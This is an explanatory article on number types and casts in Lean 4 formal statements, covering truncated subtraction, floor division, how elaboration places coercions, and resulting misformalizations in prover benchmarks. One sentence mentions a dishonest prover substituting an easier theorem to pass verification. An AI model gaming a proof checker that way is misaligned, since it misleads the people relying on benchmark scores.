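# Wrong number types and misplaced casts in formalized mathematics problems

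## What are number types, and why do they matter in a formal statement?

A proof assistant is a program that checks mathematical proofs. A user writes a theorem and its proof in the program's own language, and the program accepts or rejects the proof. Lean, now in version 4, is a proof assistant for research mathematics and software verification, and its users maintain a large shared library of formal mathematics called Mathlib. Researchers have translated thousands of competition and textbook problems into Lean and use them to train and test provers, which are AI systems that search for proofs a machine can check.

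A problem translated in this way is called a formal statement, which is a theorem written in Lean without a proof yet. Here is a small example.

```lean
theorem half_positive (x : ℝ) (hx : 0 < x) : 0 < x / 2 := by sorry
```

The line introduces a real number `x` and assumes that `x` is positive, naming this assumption `hx`. The claim, which follows the last colon outside the brackets, is that half of `x` is positive. `sorry` is a placeholder for the proof. The symbol ℝ is the number type of `x`, meaning the kind of number it is.

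Replacing ℝ with ℕ, the symbol for the natural numbers, makes the claim false. For `x = 1`, Lean computes 1/2 as 0, and 0 is not greater than 0. Lean still accepts the new line without warning, so a prover could search indefinitely for a proof that doesn't exist.

### What a checked proof certifies

According to Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions*, Lean turns every proof into an explicit object and passes it to the kernel, a small program that users have to trust. If the kernel accepts the object, the formal statement, exactly as written in the file, follows from Lean's axioms and the definitions in use.

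A proof that Lean accepts may still be a proof of the wrong statement. In Lean's usual editor, two blue check marks appear beside a finished theorem. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, they mean that Lean could interpret the statement and that the kernel accepted a proof of it. The strictest check in the chapter uses a tool named comparator, which rebuilds the proof in a sealed environment and compares the theorem with a trusted copy of the statement. This stops a dishonest prover from substituting an easier theorem, but if the trusted copy contains a mistake, comparator will accept a proof of the mistaken statement. A later edition of the Lean Language Reference states that Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, "but not whether it is the intended statement".

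Dvořák's *Pursuit of Truth and Beauty in Lean 4* (2026) uses the term "trusted code" for what a human reader still has to check, namely the final theorem statements and every definition they depend on. The machine can check the proofs. For a competition problem, the trusted code is often only a few lines long, and it includes the number types.

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026), an audit of five Lean benchmarks, describes the kernel's check as one step in the process that leads to a published score. Someone poses an informal problem, a person or program translates it, a prover attempts it, the kernel checks the attempt, and a script counts the successes. According to the paper, most defects enter at the translation step.

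Language models increasingly do the translating, a practice known as autoformalization. Their output must at least typecheck, meaning that Lean accepts it as a well-formed expression, but a statement that typechecks can still be far from the intended meaning. *LEAN-GAP* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested several systems on all 1,966 exercises of a graduate algebra textbook. The most successful was a coding agent that used Lean's error messages to revise its work until something passed. It produced at least one declaration that Lean accepted for 95.5% of the exercises, but a second model, acting as judge, rated only 51.2% of the agent's files as faithful to the exercise. Nobody calibrated the judge against experts, so the second figure is rough, and it reflects all kinds of faults, including dropped hypotheses and vacuous conclusions as well as wrong types. Still, retrying until Lean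 accepts a statement does not ensure that the statement is correct.

A formal statement that typechecks but does not state the intended claim is a misformalization. People produce them too. Dvořák reports making some that left the intended results impossible to prove until the definitions or theorem statements were changed. People often discover these mistakes when they get stuck trying to write the proof. Benchmark problems usually come without a proof, so their mistakes aren't caught this way. Lee and colleagues make the same point, and they have two mathematicians read every statement before it enters their dataset.

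### Four kinds of number

Lean's logic gives every expression a type. Four number types carry most of school and competition mathematics:

- ℕ, the natural numbers, which in Lean start at 0
- ℤ, the integers
- ℚ, the rational numbers
- ℝ, the real numbers

On paper, the natural numbers, integers, rationals and reals each sit inside the next, so the natural number 2 is also the real number 2. In Lean they are separate constructions. A natural number is either zero or the successor of another natural number. An integer is a natural number with a label that marks it as non-negative or negative. A rational is an integer numerator with a nonzero natural denominator, in lowest terms, and Mathlib builds a real number from Cauchy sequences of rationals (sequences whose terms get arbitrarily close together). The natural number 2 and the real number 2 are therefore different objects in Lean, and converting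 one to the other requires a cast, also called a coercion. Lean displays a cast as an upward arrow, so if `n` is a natural number, `↑n` can stand for the corresponding real.

Authors seldom type the arrow. They write `x + n` with `x` real and `n` natural, and Lean inserts the cast during elaboration, the step that fills in every type and cast the author left out. An author can guide elaboration with a type ascription, a type written beside an expression, as in `(1/2 : ℝ)`. The next section explains the rules Lean follows.

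The number types also share arithmetic symbols. The symbol `/` stands for a different function on each of ℕ, ℤ, ℚ and ℝ, and Lean chooses among them during elaboration according to the types it finds. *Natural numbers*, an older page of Lean's documentation, shows the effect with subtraction. `5 - 10` on its own evaluates to 0, but `(5:Int) - 10`, where the first number is marked as an integer, evaluates to −5. In the page's other example, `3 - 5` has no such mark but is still integer subtraction, because it is passed to a function that is defined elsewhere in the file as taking an integer.

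### The same expression under each type

The table gives the value of four expressions when Lean elaborates the whole expression in the type at the head of the column.

| Expression | ℕ | ℤ | ℚ | ℝ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7/2 | 3 | 3 | 7/2 | 7/2 |
| 2 − 5 | 0 | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| −7/2 | rejected: ℕ has no negation | −4 | −7/2 | −7/2 |
| 1/0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only one cell produces an error, because the minus sign in front of the 7 has no meaning on ℕ. Every other cell has a value. Lean's functions are total, meaning they return a value for every input of the right type, even where a mathematician would call the expression undefined.

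The entries for ℕ follow from the definitions. Subtraction on ℕ steps down one at a time and stays at 0 once it gets there, so 2 − 5 = 0. This is known as truncated subtraction. Division on ℕ counts how many times the divisor can be subtracted, and Lean drops the remainder. For example, 2 can be subtracted from 7 three times, leaving 1, so 7/2 = 3. The Lean Language Reference's *Natural Numbers* notes that this is sometimes called floor division. The definition only does this count when the divisor is positive and otherwise returns 0, so 1/0 = 0. Mathlib also uses 0 as the value of division by zero in ℚ and ℝ.

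Newcomers tend to find this alarming. In a thread in the Zulip Chat Archive (2024), which records the Lean community's chat forum, a beginner who had just learned that 4/3 = 1 suggested that Lean should give an error or at least a warning. Michael Stoll replied that this is a common trap, and that division on naturals and integers always has a value, which need not agree with their quotient as rationals. Kevin Buzzard gave the structural reason in another thread of the Zulip Chat Archive (2023). Subtraction takes two members of a type and returns a member of that type, so subtracting two naturals has to give a natural, and only the choice of which natural is open to debate.

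Lean could instead have required a proof, at every subtraction, that the second number is no larger than the first. When Weng (2023) asked on the forum why Lean accepts 0 − 1 = 0, Henrik Böving answered that such a rule would make many things tedious, since most subtractions on ℕ already satisfy the condition implicitly. He added that other proof assistants also return filler values.

This convention works well for people writing proofs, where the filler values rarely cause problems because the useful lemmas require the missing conditions. For instance, the rule that a number times its inverse is 1 applies in Lean only after the user has shown that the number is not 0. But Lean doesn't require such conditions when someone writes `1/x` or `a - b` in a problem statement. The expression uses the total function even if the author didn't have its filler values in mind, so the author has to add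 any condition needed for the expression to make sense.

### Which way integers round

The entry −4 for −7/2 on ℤ needs some care, because programming languages disagree about it and so do the sources on Lean. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Integers*, `/` on ℤ is Euclidean division. Its quotient is the one that leaves a remainder of at least 0 and less than the absolute value of the divisor. Written as a rounding rule for x/y:

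- if y > 0, Lean rounds the exact quotient down, to ⌊x/y⌋
- if y < 0, Lean rounds it up, to ⌈x/y⌉
- if y = 0, the result is 0

For −7/2 the divisor is positive, so Lean rounds the exact quotient, −3.5, down to −4, leaving a remainder of −7 + 8 = 1. Lean parses −7/2 as (−7)/2. By contrast, −(7/2) is −3, because Lean rounds 7/2 down to 3 before negating it.

The documentation for *Init.Data.Int.DivMod.Basic*, the Lean source file that defines the operation, gives worked examples of this convention and of two others that Lean offers under separate names.

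| Convention | 12/7 | −12/7 | 12/(−7) | −12/(−7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean, the meaning of `/` | 1 | −2 | −1 | 2 |
| Always down (`fdiv`) | 1 | −2 | −2 | 1 |
| Toward zero (`tdiv`) | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

In an appendix on their automated checkers, Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe integer division in Lean as truncating toward zero. This was true of early versions, but the developers changed `/` to follow the Euclidean rule, in agreement with Mathlib and with SMT-LIB, the common input language of a family of automated solvers. Dvořák, working in Lean 4.18, also gives the Euclidean rule. The error probably doesn't affect the audit's counts, since −7/2 loses its fraction and is suspicious under either convention. It would mislead someone working out by hand whether a statement is true. Over the integers, `x / 2 = 0` has the solutions 0 and 1 in Lean, while truncation toward zero would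 add −1.

When the divisor is positive, as it usually is in competition problems, Euclidean division gives the same result as rounding the exact quotient down, so "floor division" is a fair name for the operation on ℤ as well as on ℕ.

### Three different mistakes

Three distinct errors grow out of these conventions, and each needs its own repair.

The first is a variable declared over the wrong numbers. In one problem that Ammanamanchi and colleagues discuss, P = t² − 12t + 180 on days t = 1 to 6, and the task is to find when P equals 160, which is on day 2. The formal version declares `t` as a natural number, which looks reasonable for a day but makes the subtraction truncate. Since t² is smaller than 12t on all six days, t² − 12t is always 0 and P is always 180, so the claim that P = 160 exactly when t = 2 is false. Declaring `t` as an integer fixes the statement.

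Division can also silently round down when every variable has a sensible type. Another problem in the audit asks for the smallest integer n with 1/2 < n/9, which is 5. In the formal version, both fractions are divisions of naturals. The left side is 0 and the right side stays at 0 until n reaches 9, so the formal answer is 9. n can be a whole number, but the division should have taken place in ℚ or ℝ. A type ascription on one side of the inequality is guaranteed to fix the other only if the cast lands inside the fraction.

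The third error is a cast at the wrong point. Suppose `a` and `b` are the natural numbers 7 and 2 and the problem calls for their real quotient. The expression `↑a / ↑b` converts first and then divides, which gives 3.5. The expression `↑(a / b)` divides first, on ℕ, and then converts the result, which gives the real number 3. Both have type ℝ and typecheck. Subtraction behaves the same way. Ben Eltschig points out in the Zulip Chat Archive (2024) that `(a - b : ℤ)` converts `a` and `b` before subtracting, so 2 and 5 give −3, whereas casting their natural-number difference gives 0.

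The audit's count of "domain" errors is not a count of number-type errors, because its categories split number-type errors between them. Its instructions list truncating division as a sign of a wrong domain, but they put the 1/2 < n/9 problem under mismatched definitions.

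## How does Lean choose a number type and place the casts?

Suppose `n` is a natural number and a formalization contains the faulty inequality `1/2 < n/9`. Changing it to `(1/2 : ℝ) < n / 9` fixes both fractions, even though only the left one has a type annotation, while changing it to `(1/2 : ℝ) < ↑(n / 9)` fixes only the left one. Both results follow from a special procedure that Lean 4 uses for arithmetic.

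### The operator tree

An ordinary function specifies the type of each input. If the author supplies a natural number where the function expects an integer, Lean tries to insert a cast, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Coercions*. Arithmetic symbols don't fix their types this way. In Lean 4, the two inputs of `+` and its result may all have different types, so `x + n`, with `x` real and `n` natural, contains no mismatch to trigger a cast. With this mechanism alone, Lean would search for a rule that adds a natural number to a real, find none and report an error.

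Jones (2024), in *Glitch?*, asked the Lean forum about a calculation that had come out wrong, and among the replies is an explanation of how Lean gets around this. It is by Kyle Miller, who wrote Lean's present treatment of exponents. Lean handles an entire arithmetic expression at once. Condensed from Lean's *Auxiliary elaboration functions*, the documentation for this part of the source code, the steps are:

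1. Lean turns the expression into a tree. Operators such as `+`, `-`, `*` and `/` are the branching points, and plain brackets only group them. Everything else is a leaf, including variables, numerals and function applications.
2. Lean elaborates each leaf separately, with no expected type, meaning no hint from outside about what type the leaf should have.
3. Lean looks for a maximal type, one to which it can cast every leaf. A type counts as smaller than another if there is a cast from the first to the second, so ℕ is smaller than ℤ, ℤ than ℚ, and ℚ than ℝ. If the whole expression has an expected type, that type joins the comparison.
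4. Lean inserts a cast at every leaf whose type is smaller than the maximal one.

Lean's source code uses `binop%` to mark the two-input operators that take part in this. Authors never type it, because `a + b` expands to an expression that uses it.

Miller's example is `x + (y + 2) * f z`, whose leaves are `x`, `y`, `2` and `f z`. If `x` is a real number, `y` is a natural number and `f z` is an integer, the maximal type is ℝ. Lean then produces `x + (↑y + 2) * ↑(f z)`, with every operation on the reals.

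When neither of two types can be cast to the other, Lean skips the casting step and leaves the expression as it is. For example, a 5 × 4 matrix and a 4 × 8 matrix have a product, but there is no cast between their types. This can't happen among ℕ, ℤ, ℚ and ℝ, since for any two of them, one can be cast to the other. The order in which they appear does affect the computing time. In the thread that Jones started, Michael Stoll measured 387 heartbeats (Lean's unit of computing effort) for a sum and 44 for the same sum reversed. In the slower order, Lean looked for a cast that doesn't exist before it tried the other direction.

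Since casts go to the leaves, they happen before any arithmetic. In *Coercions from Nat to Int*, Duchon (2024) found that `((3:ℕ) - (4:ℕ)) + (2:ℤ)` evaluates to 1, because the bracket is part of the tree and Lean casts 3 and 4 to ℤ before subtracting. Duchon had expected the bracket to truncate to the natural number 0 and Lean to then cast this 0 to an integer, giving 2. Replacing the minus sign with the named function `Nat.sub` did give 2, because a function application is a leaf and Lean can cast only its result.

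It also follows that one real leaf changes every division in its tree. In C, `7/2 + 0.5` is 3.5, because the compiler chooses the type of division from its two operands. In Lean, with naturals `m = 7` and `n = 2` and real `x = 0.5`, `m / n + x` is 4. Without the `+ x`, `m / n` is 3.

### What a type ascription does

With `m` and `n` still natural, consider the following expression.

```lean
(m / n : ℝ)
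```

Both leaves have type ℕ, so without the ascription the maximal type would be ℕ. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Type Ascription*, an ascription gives Lean the expected type of the expression, which Lean uses to insert casts. In *Auxiliary elaboration functions*, de Moura and Miller give prototype code for the current procedure that makes the expected type the first candidate for the maximal type. Here ℝ is the first candidate and neither leaf replaces it, so Lean casts both leaves to ℝ. The result is `↑m / ↑n`, which equals 3.5.

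Two examples with other operators agree with this trace. In the thread that Jones started, Mario Carneiro showed that `(x + y : Int)`, with `x` and `y` natural, elaborates to `↑x + ↑y`. The Lean Language Reference's *Coercing Between Types* defines a function with body `n - k` that takes two naturals and returns an integer. The return type acts as the expected type, so Lean casts each input before subtracting, and the inputs 4 and 8 give −4.

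The prototype code looks for further operators inside plain brackets, but it treats an expression with an ascription as a leaf. In `x + (m / n : ℕ)`, the real `x` therefore does not affect the division, which gives 3 before the cast. An author who wants floor division inside a real expression can write it this way. The Lean Language Reference's *Coercion Insertion* recommends nested ascriptions for precise control over casts. For example, `((m / n : ℕ) : ℝ)` states the type of the division and then the type of the result.

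### How = and ≤ connect their two sides

Most formal statements are equations or inequalities, where the expected type doesn't help Lean choose a number type because `x = y` is a proposition, not a number. Relations such as `=` and `≤` therefore use a variant, `binrel%`, which applies the same tree procedure to both sides and ignores the expected type. A comment in Lean's source, reproduced in LeanSearch's *Init.Notation*, explains why this is needed. If `n` is natural and `i` is an integer, Lean's ordinary method fails on `n = i` because it takes the type from the left and there is no cast from ℤ to ℕ. `binrel%` succeeds because it also tries the cast from ℕ to ℤ.

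Types therefore cross the equals sign in both directions. Take a real number `x`:

```lean
x = m / n
```

The leaves are `x`, `m` and `n`, and the maximal type is ℝ. Lean produces `x = ↑m / ↑n`, so the right-hand side is 3.5. The same rule applies to subtraction. In the forum thread *Regression in coercion inference*, Carneiro (2022) reported that Lean had stopped accepting `a = b - c` with `a` an integer and `b` and `c` natural, because it was looking for a subtraction that takes two naturals to an integer. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, changed `binrel%` so that it always puts casts at the leaves. The statement now elaborates with a cast on each of `b` and `c`.

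An explicit arrow gives a different result.

```lean
x = ↑(m / n)
```

The arrow and the bracketed expression after it form a single leaf, so Lean divides in ℕ before it casts, and the right-hand side is 3. The Lean Language Reference documents the same order for subtraction. A second version of its function has the body `↑(n - k)` and returns 0 for the inputs 4 and 8.

These two traces also explain the two attempted repairs of `1/2 < n/9`. In `(1/2 : ℝ) < n / 9`, the ascription makes the left side a real leaf, and `n` and `9` are leaves of the same tree, so the division on the right is also real. In the other version, the arrow separates `n / 9` from that tree, so the division does not become real.

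By the same rule, number types affect each other only within a single relation. Separate hypotheses have separate trees, and so do two equations joined by "and". Even if a theorem introduces `x` as a real number and uses it correctly in one hypothesis, `m / n = k` in the next hypothesis still uses floor division if `m`, `n` and `k` are natural numbers.

### Why a bare numeral becomes a natural number

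A numeral such as `2` has no fixed type when Lean reads it. The Lean Language Reference's *Numeric Literals* explains that Lean interprets it through an overloaded function, `OfNat.ofNat`, which many types support. In an arithmetic tree, a numeral does not affect the choice of maximal type and takes the type determined by the other leaves. If `x` is real, the 2 in `x / 2` is therefore a real number with no cast, and Lean displays it without an arrow.

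When nothing else in the expression has a known type and Lean has no other way to choose one, it gives numerals the default type ℕ. A line that contains only numerals therefore uses natural-number arithmetic, even in the middle of a proof about reals.

A minus sign changes the default to the integers. Lean has no negative numerals, so `-5` is negation applied to 5, and ℕ has no negation. This caused the calculation that puzzled Jones. A proof about real numbers contained the step −1 ≤ (−1/2) · 2, which Lean displayed as −1 ≤ −2. The line had no variables, so Lean treated the numbers as integers, where −1/2 is −1 and (−1/2) · 2 is therefore −2. David Loeffler called this "a really annoying foot-gun" and asked whether there was a way to switch it off.

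Massot (2025), in *Numeric literals*, wanted every numeral in one file to default to ℝ for a class of students. Kim Morrison supplied a three-line declaration that does this. Miller warned that such a default cannot be local to a file or removed later, so it would also affect every file that builds on that one. Massot then found that the default interfered with powers in the file such as `1^3`, whose exponents should be natural numbers. After an attempt to exempt the exponents, the statement looked right, but `norm_num`, Mathlib's tactic for numerical calculation, could no longer prove it.

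The usual remedy is a type ascription. When asked how to write one half as a rational, Carneiro gave `(1/2 : ℚ)`, which ascribes the type to the whole expression. Writing `(1 : ℚ) / 2` gives the same value because, by the tree rule, one rational leaf is enough to make the whole tree rational.

### Why exponents are separate

Mathlib has two power functions on the reals, one for natural exponents and one for real exponents. In `x ^ 2`, a mathematician almost always means the one for natural exponents, which is repeated multiplication. But if Lean treated `^` like `+`, the 2 would be a leaf of the same tree as `x` and would become a real number. Lean's documentation gives this as the reason `^` has a separate marker, `rightact%`, which includes the base in the tree but not the exponent. The documentation's other example is `2 ^ n + y`, with `n` natural and `y` real. The 2 should become real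 so that the addition makes sense, while `n` should stay natural.

Early versions of Lean 4 treated `^` like the other operators. In *How to convert the 2:N to 2:R in proof?* (Jones, 2023), a proof about square roots fails because one expression contains a square with the natural exponent 2 and another contains one with the real exponent 2, though the two look the same on the page. Many Mathlib files at the time had an extra line that switched off the tree procedure for powers. In *addressing lean4#2220 (HPow elaboration)* (2023), Miller proposed that `x ^ y` should take its type information from `x` alone. A formal proposal, *RFC for fixing lean4#2220* (Miller, 2023), followed that November, and the change was part of Lean by December.

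If the exponent's type is still undetermined after this, Lean uses a default. Van de Meent (2024), in *HomogeneousPow instances in mathlib*, describes two default settings, one that makes the exponent a natural number and one that gives it the same type as the base. Van de Meent found the second setting only for `Float`, the type of floating-point numbers.

This arrangement works well for `x ^ 2` but badly for a fractional exponent.

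```lean
x ^ (1/2)
```

Lean elaborates the exponent separately. Nothing gives its two numerals a type, so they become natural numbers and 1/2 is 0. The expression is then `x ^ 0`, which is 1 for every real `x`. This trace is an inference from the exponent rule and the numeral default. A recent thread, *Equality of two finite sums* (Domingo Pasarin, 2026), confirms the part about exponents. Pasarin meant the 1/3 in `x^(1/k - 1/3)` as a real number, but it turned out to be an integer division with value 0. Writing `x ^ (1/2 : ℝ)` gives the square root, as Alex J. Best advised in Jones's earlier thread.

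Under the old treatment, `x ^ (1/2)` would probably have come out right, because the 1 and the 2 would have been leaves of an expression tree whose type was real. The change made squares and cubes reliable but roots less so. This is reasonable for competition problems, where whole-number powers are far more common, but an author has to mark the type of every fractional exponent by hand.

### Why a cast cannot enter a leaf

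Lean elaborates the leaves before it determines the maximal type, so it can put a cast in front of a leaf but cannot change anything inside it. This makes no difference for a variable, but it can change the value of a leaf that contains its own arithmetic. The most common example is a finite sum, which Lean treats as a leaf because ∑ is not one of its arithmetic operators.

```lean
x = ∑ i ∈ Finset.range 3, i / 2
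```

`Finset.range 3` is the set of natural numbers 0, 1 and 2, so `i` is natural. The tree for the equation has two leaves, `x` and the entire sum. Lean elaborates the sum without an expected type, and inside it `i / 2` is a small tree of its own, with one natural leaf and one numeral. Its maximal type is ℕ. The three terms are 0, 0 and 1, and their sum is the natural number 1. Only then does Lean compare the sum with `x` and cast the finished total:

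```lean
x = ↑(∑ i ∈ Finset.range 3, i / 2)
```

The right-hand side is 1. With real division, the terms would be 0, 0.5 and 1, which sum to 1.5. This result is also derived from the rule. The closest support is Miller's statement to Jones that casts cannot go inside leaves such as `Finset.sum`.

Lean does pass a leaf's type outward. In *elaboration issue involving powers and sums*, van Doorn (2024) had an equation with a natural number `x` on the left and a sum of terms `y * x ^ 2` on the right, where `y` was an integer. Lean rejected it. Miller found that Lean was determining the type of the power too late to use it in typing the equation, and wrote a fix. Lean now infers from `y` that the sum is an integer and casts the `x` on the left to match. In the sum of `i / 2`, the real number is outside and the naturals are inside, and Lean does not pass the type inward.

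Putting the type inside the sum, as in `(i : ℝ) / 2`, solves the problem. An ascription around the sum alone, `(∑ i ∈ Finset.range 3, i / 2 : ℝ)`, should also work. Miller explains in a reply to Duchon that, for functions outside the tree procedure, Lean passes the expected type inward and places the casts there too. Since there is no arithmetic operator between the ascription and the sum, the term `i / 2` gets the expected type ℝ. If the ascription also covers something added to the sum, as in `(∑ i ∈ Finset.range 3, i / 2 + x : ℝ)`, the sum is again a leaf of a tree and its value is 1.

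Function applications follow the same pattern, except that a function sets the expected types of its inputs. In `x + Real.sqrt (m / n)`, the division is real because `Real.sqrt` takes a real number. `Nat.sqrt`, which rounds the square root down to a natural number, takes a natural number, so the division in `x + Nat.sqrt (m / n)` is floor division.

Miller has suggested two ways to pass type information into a leaf. Lean could elaborate every leaf a second time once it has computed the maximal type, but this would take a lot of computation. Lean could also have a new marker, `bigop%`, for sums and similar notation, but Miller worries that adding such cases one by one would gradually turn the arithmetic procedure into a replacement for all of elaboration. In the discussion with van Doorn, Miller called the matter "a big open question".

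### What Lean 3 did

Lean 3, the previous version, had no operator tree. Both inputs of `+` and its result had to share one type, and Lean passed the expected type inward. Lewis and Madelaine (2020), in *Simplifying Casts and Coercions*, describe how Lean 3 inserted a cast where a function application failed to typecheck, typically at a leaf. This made the result depend on the order of the terms. With `z` an integer and `n` a natural number, the tree procedure accepts both `z + n` and `n + z`, but Lean 3 rejected `n + z` because `n` had already fixed the type as ℕ.

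Lean 3 handled sums better. In `x = ∑ i ∈ Finset.range 3, i / 2`, it would have passed the type of `x` through the sum to `i / 2`, giving a value of 1.5. This is an inference from Miller's descriptions of the older method.

Lean 4 introduced operators with three independent types, which at first made competition problems hard to write. Selsam (2021) tried to formalize olympiad problems in an early version and reported in *elab goals for concrete arith* that arithmetic expressions were "the biggest pain point by far". Carneiro listed the expressions that failed. One was the division of two natural numbers where a rational or larger type was expected, as in `(m / n : ℝ)`, which had worked in Lean 3. Selsam also proposed, in a draft list of goals, that Lean should reject subtraction on ℕ altogether, which Carneiro thought would be disruptive.

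Two years later powers were still causing trouble. Buzzard (2023), in *auto-coercion hell*, wanted to state a formula for the sum of the fifth powers of the numbers below n:

∑ i⁵ = (4(n(n−1)/2)³ − (n(n−1)/2)²)/3

The formula contains both subtraction and division, and Buzzard's habit in such cases is to "get the heck out of the naturals ASAP". In Lean 3, a single cast of `i` to ℚ on the left made the right-hand side rational. The same statement failed to compile in Lean 4 until Buzzard added ascriptions by trial and error. Under the present rules, one cast should be enough again, because the left side is a rational leaf and the bases of the powers on the right now belong to the same tree.

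Buzzard still missed the older method a year later. In the thread that Jones started, Buzzard called the Lean 3 algorithm easy to understand and very predictable, and said that with Lean 4 he writes an expression first and then looks at how Lean has elaborated it.

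## When does moving a cast change the value?

In Lean, `↑(a + b)` adds two natural numbers and then converts the sum to a real number, while `↑a + ↑b` converts each number before adding. Both give the same real number. With `/` in place of `+`, the order can change the result. For 7 and 2, dividing first gives 3 and converting first gives 3.5.

Moving a cast can change the value of a subtraction, division or square root. It does not affect addition, multiplication or powers with natural exponents.

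### The lemmas and their conditions

Mathlib has a lemma for each of the basic operations. Here `a` and `b` are natural numbers.

| Lemma | Equation | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| `Nat.cast_add` | `↑(a + b) = ↑a + ↑b` | none |
| `Nat.cast_mul` | `↑(a * b) = ↑a * ↑b` | none |
| `Nat.cast_sub` | `↑(a - b) = ↑a - ↑b` | b ≤ a |
| `Nat.cast_div` | `↑(a / b) = ↑a / ↑b` | b divides a, and ↑b ≠ 0 |

Moving a natural-number cast across addition doesn't change the value. According to LeanSearch's *Mathlib.Data.Nat.Cast.Defs*, which reproduces the Mathlib file of that name, the cast sends 0 to 0 and n + 1 to ↑n + 1. Adding 1 before the cast therefore gives the same result as adding 1 after it, and by induction the same holds for adding any `b`. Multiplying by a natural number is repeated addition, so `Nat.cast_mul` in Mathlib needs no condition either. A natural power is repeated multiplication, so moving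 the cast across it also preserves the value.

The subtraction lemma in LeanSearch's *Mathlib.Data.Int.Cast.Basic* requires `b ≤ a`. Its proof uses `a - b + b = a`, which fails on ℕ when `b` is larger than `a`. In that case `↑(a - b)` is 0, while `↑a - ↑b` is negative. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) mention that people easily overlook truncation inside absolute values in *FormalRx*, a system for diagnosing faulty autoformalizations. With `a = 2` and `b = 5`, `|↑a - ↑b|` is 3 but `|↑(a - b)|` is 0.

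The division lemma, in LeanSearch's *Mathlib.Data.Nat.Cast.Field*, holds because if `b` divides `a`, then `a` is `b * k` for some `k`, and both sides of the equation equal `k`. The condition ↑b ≠ 0 matters mostly for number systems such as arithmetic modulo 5, where the cast of 5 is 0. For ℚ and ℝ, Mathlib has a variant without this condition, `Nat.cast_div_charZero`, because both sides are 0 when `b` is 0. So in ℚ and ℝ, casting before dividing gives a different value from casting after exactly when `b` is positive and the division leaves a remainder.

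The conditions under which moving a cast preserves the value depend on the source and target types. The next table shows when `↑(a - b)` equals `↑a - ↑b` and when `↑(a / b)` equals `↑a / ↑b`.

| Cast | Subtraction | Division |
|---|---|---|
| ℕ to ℤ | if b ≤ a | always |
| ℕ to ℚ or ℝ | if b ≤ a | if b divides a, or b = 0 |
| ℤ to ℚ or ℝ | always | if b divides a, or b = 0 |
| ℚ to ℝ | always | always |

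Dividing natural numbers before or after casting them to ℤ gives the same value, because division in both types rounds a non-negative quotient down. Replacing ℕ with ℤ throughout a statement therefore fixes subtraction but not division.

For a longer expression, an author can check the operations inside the bracket one at a time. `↑((a + b) * c)` needs no check. The division in `↑(n * (n - 1) / 2)` is always exact, because one of two consecutive numbers is even. The subtraction fails its condition when `n` is 0, since 0 − 1 is 0 in ℕ and −1 in ℝ, but both versions then multiply by 0, so the value doesn't change. A failed condition is a reason to work out the value, which may still be right.

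### How large the error can be

When the two orders of division disagree, the version with the cast outside is always the smaller one. LeanSearch's *Mathlib.Data.Nat.Cast.Order.Field* records this as the lemma `Nat.cast_div_le`, which holds for all natural numbers:

↑(a / b) ≤ ↑a / ↑b

If `b` is 0, both sides are 0. Otherwise, let q be the natural-number quotient `a / b`.

1. q is the number of times `b` fits into `a`, so q · b ≤ a.
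2. Casting both sides preserves the inequality, and the cast passes through the multiplication, so ↑q · ↑b ≤ ↑a.
3. ↑b is positive, so dividing by it gives ↑q ≤ ↑a / ↑b.

The difference between the two sides is the remainder divided by `b`, which is always less than 1. Mathlib also has a lemma that natural division is the floor of the quotient in ℚ or ℝ. Rounding down 1000/3 loses only a third out of more than 333, but when `a` is positive and smaller than `b`, the whole quotient is rounded down to 0.

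Truncated subtraction errs in the other direction, and the error can be arbitrarily large. On ℕ, 2 − 500 is 0, which is 498 too large. The inequality for division can also reverse on ℤ, because Lean rounds up when the divisor is negative. For example, 7/(−2) is −3, which is greater than −3.5.

### A probability that becomes 0

Suppose a box holds 10 items, 4 of them favourable, and someone draws 2 at random. There are 6 ways to choose 2 of the 4 favourable items and 45 ways to choose 2 of the 10, so the probability that both are favourable is 6/45 = 2/15.

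Mathlib writes the number of ways to choose `k` items from `n` as `Nat.choose n k`, and the result is a natural number. Here are two ways to turn the calculation into a real number:

```lean
↑(Nat.choose 4 2 / Nat.choose 10 2)      -- 0
↑(Nat.choose 4 2) / ↑(Nat.choose 10 2)   -- 2/15
```

With the cast outside the division, Lean divides 6 by 45 on ℕ, gets 0 and converts it to the real number 0. With casts on the numerator and denominator, it divides 6 by 45 on ℝ. Both lines have the same functions, numbers and division sign, and both have type ℝ. They look just as similar when the author uses type ascriptions:

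```lean
((Nat.choose 4 2 / Nat.choose 10 2 : ℕ) : ℝ)   -- 0
(Nat.choose 4 2 / Nat.choose 10 2 : ℝ)         -- 2/15
```

Natural-number division and field division can look the same even in documentation. The plain-language description of `Nat.cast_div_charZero` on LeanSearch writes the equation as (m / n) = m / n, then explains that the left side uses the former and the right side the latter.

A misplaced cast is especially likely to change a probability. The number of favourable outcomes is never larger than the total, so division in ℕ gives 1 if every outcome is favourable and 0 otherwise. This also makes complements wrong. If the chance of drawing only favourable items is 2/15, the chance of drawing at least one unfavourable item is 1 − 2/15 = 13/15, but the misplaced cast gives 1 − 0 = 1.

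The cast can be far from the division. If an author first writes `let p := Nat.choose 4 2 / Nat.choose 10 2` and later uses `(p : ℝ)`, `p` is already the natural number 0 when Lean casts it.

An author can also want floor division and get real division. In *Casting*, Bailey (2021) asked the Lean forum about `2 * n / 3` with `n` equal to 1. Bailey wanted Lean to compute it on ℕ, giving 0, and then cast the result to ℝ. But `((2 * n / 3) : ℝ)` made Lean cast `n` first, giving 2/3. An inner ascription, `(((2 * n / 3) : ℕ) : ℝ)`, gave 0. Kyle Miller pointed out that an explicit arrow before the bracket also works.

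Eric Wieser explained in the same thread that `(x : T)` is only a type ascription, but people read it as an instruction to cast `x` to `T`. Yaël Dillies added that this is very confusing for beginners. Bailey was using Lean 3, but Lean 4 gives the same two values.

### Casts downward

Casts from ℕ to ℤ, ℚ and ℝ don't change the number's value. Conversions in the other direction can't always preserve it, because −3 has no counterpart in ℕ and 2.5 has none in ℤ. Lean doesn't insert these conversions automatically, so the author has to name the function to use.

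| Function | From | To | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `Int.toNat` | ℤ | ℕ | the same number, or 0 if it is negative |
| `Int.natAbs` | ℤ | ℕ | the absolute value |
| `Int.floor`, written `⌊x⌋` | ℝ | ℤ | the greatest integer ≤ x |
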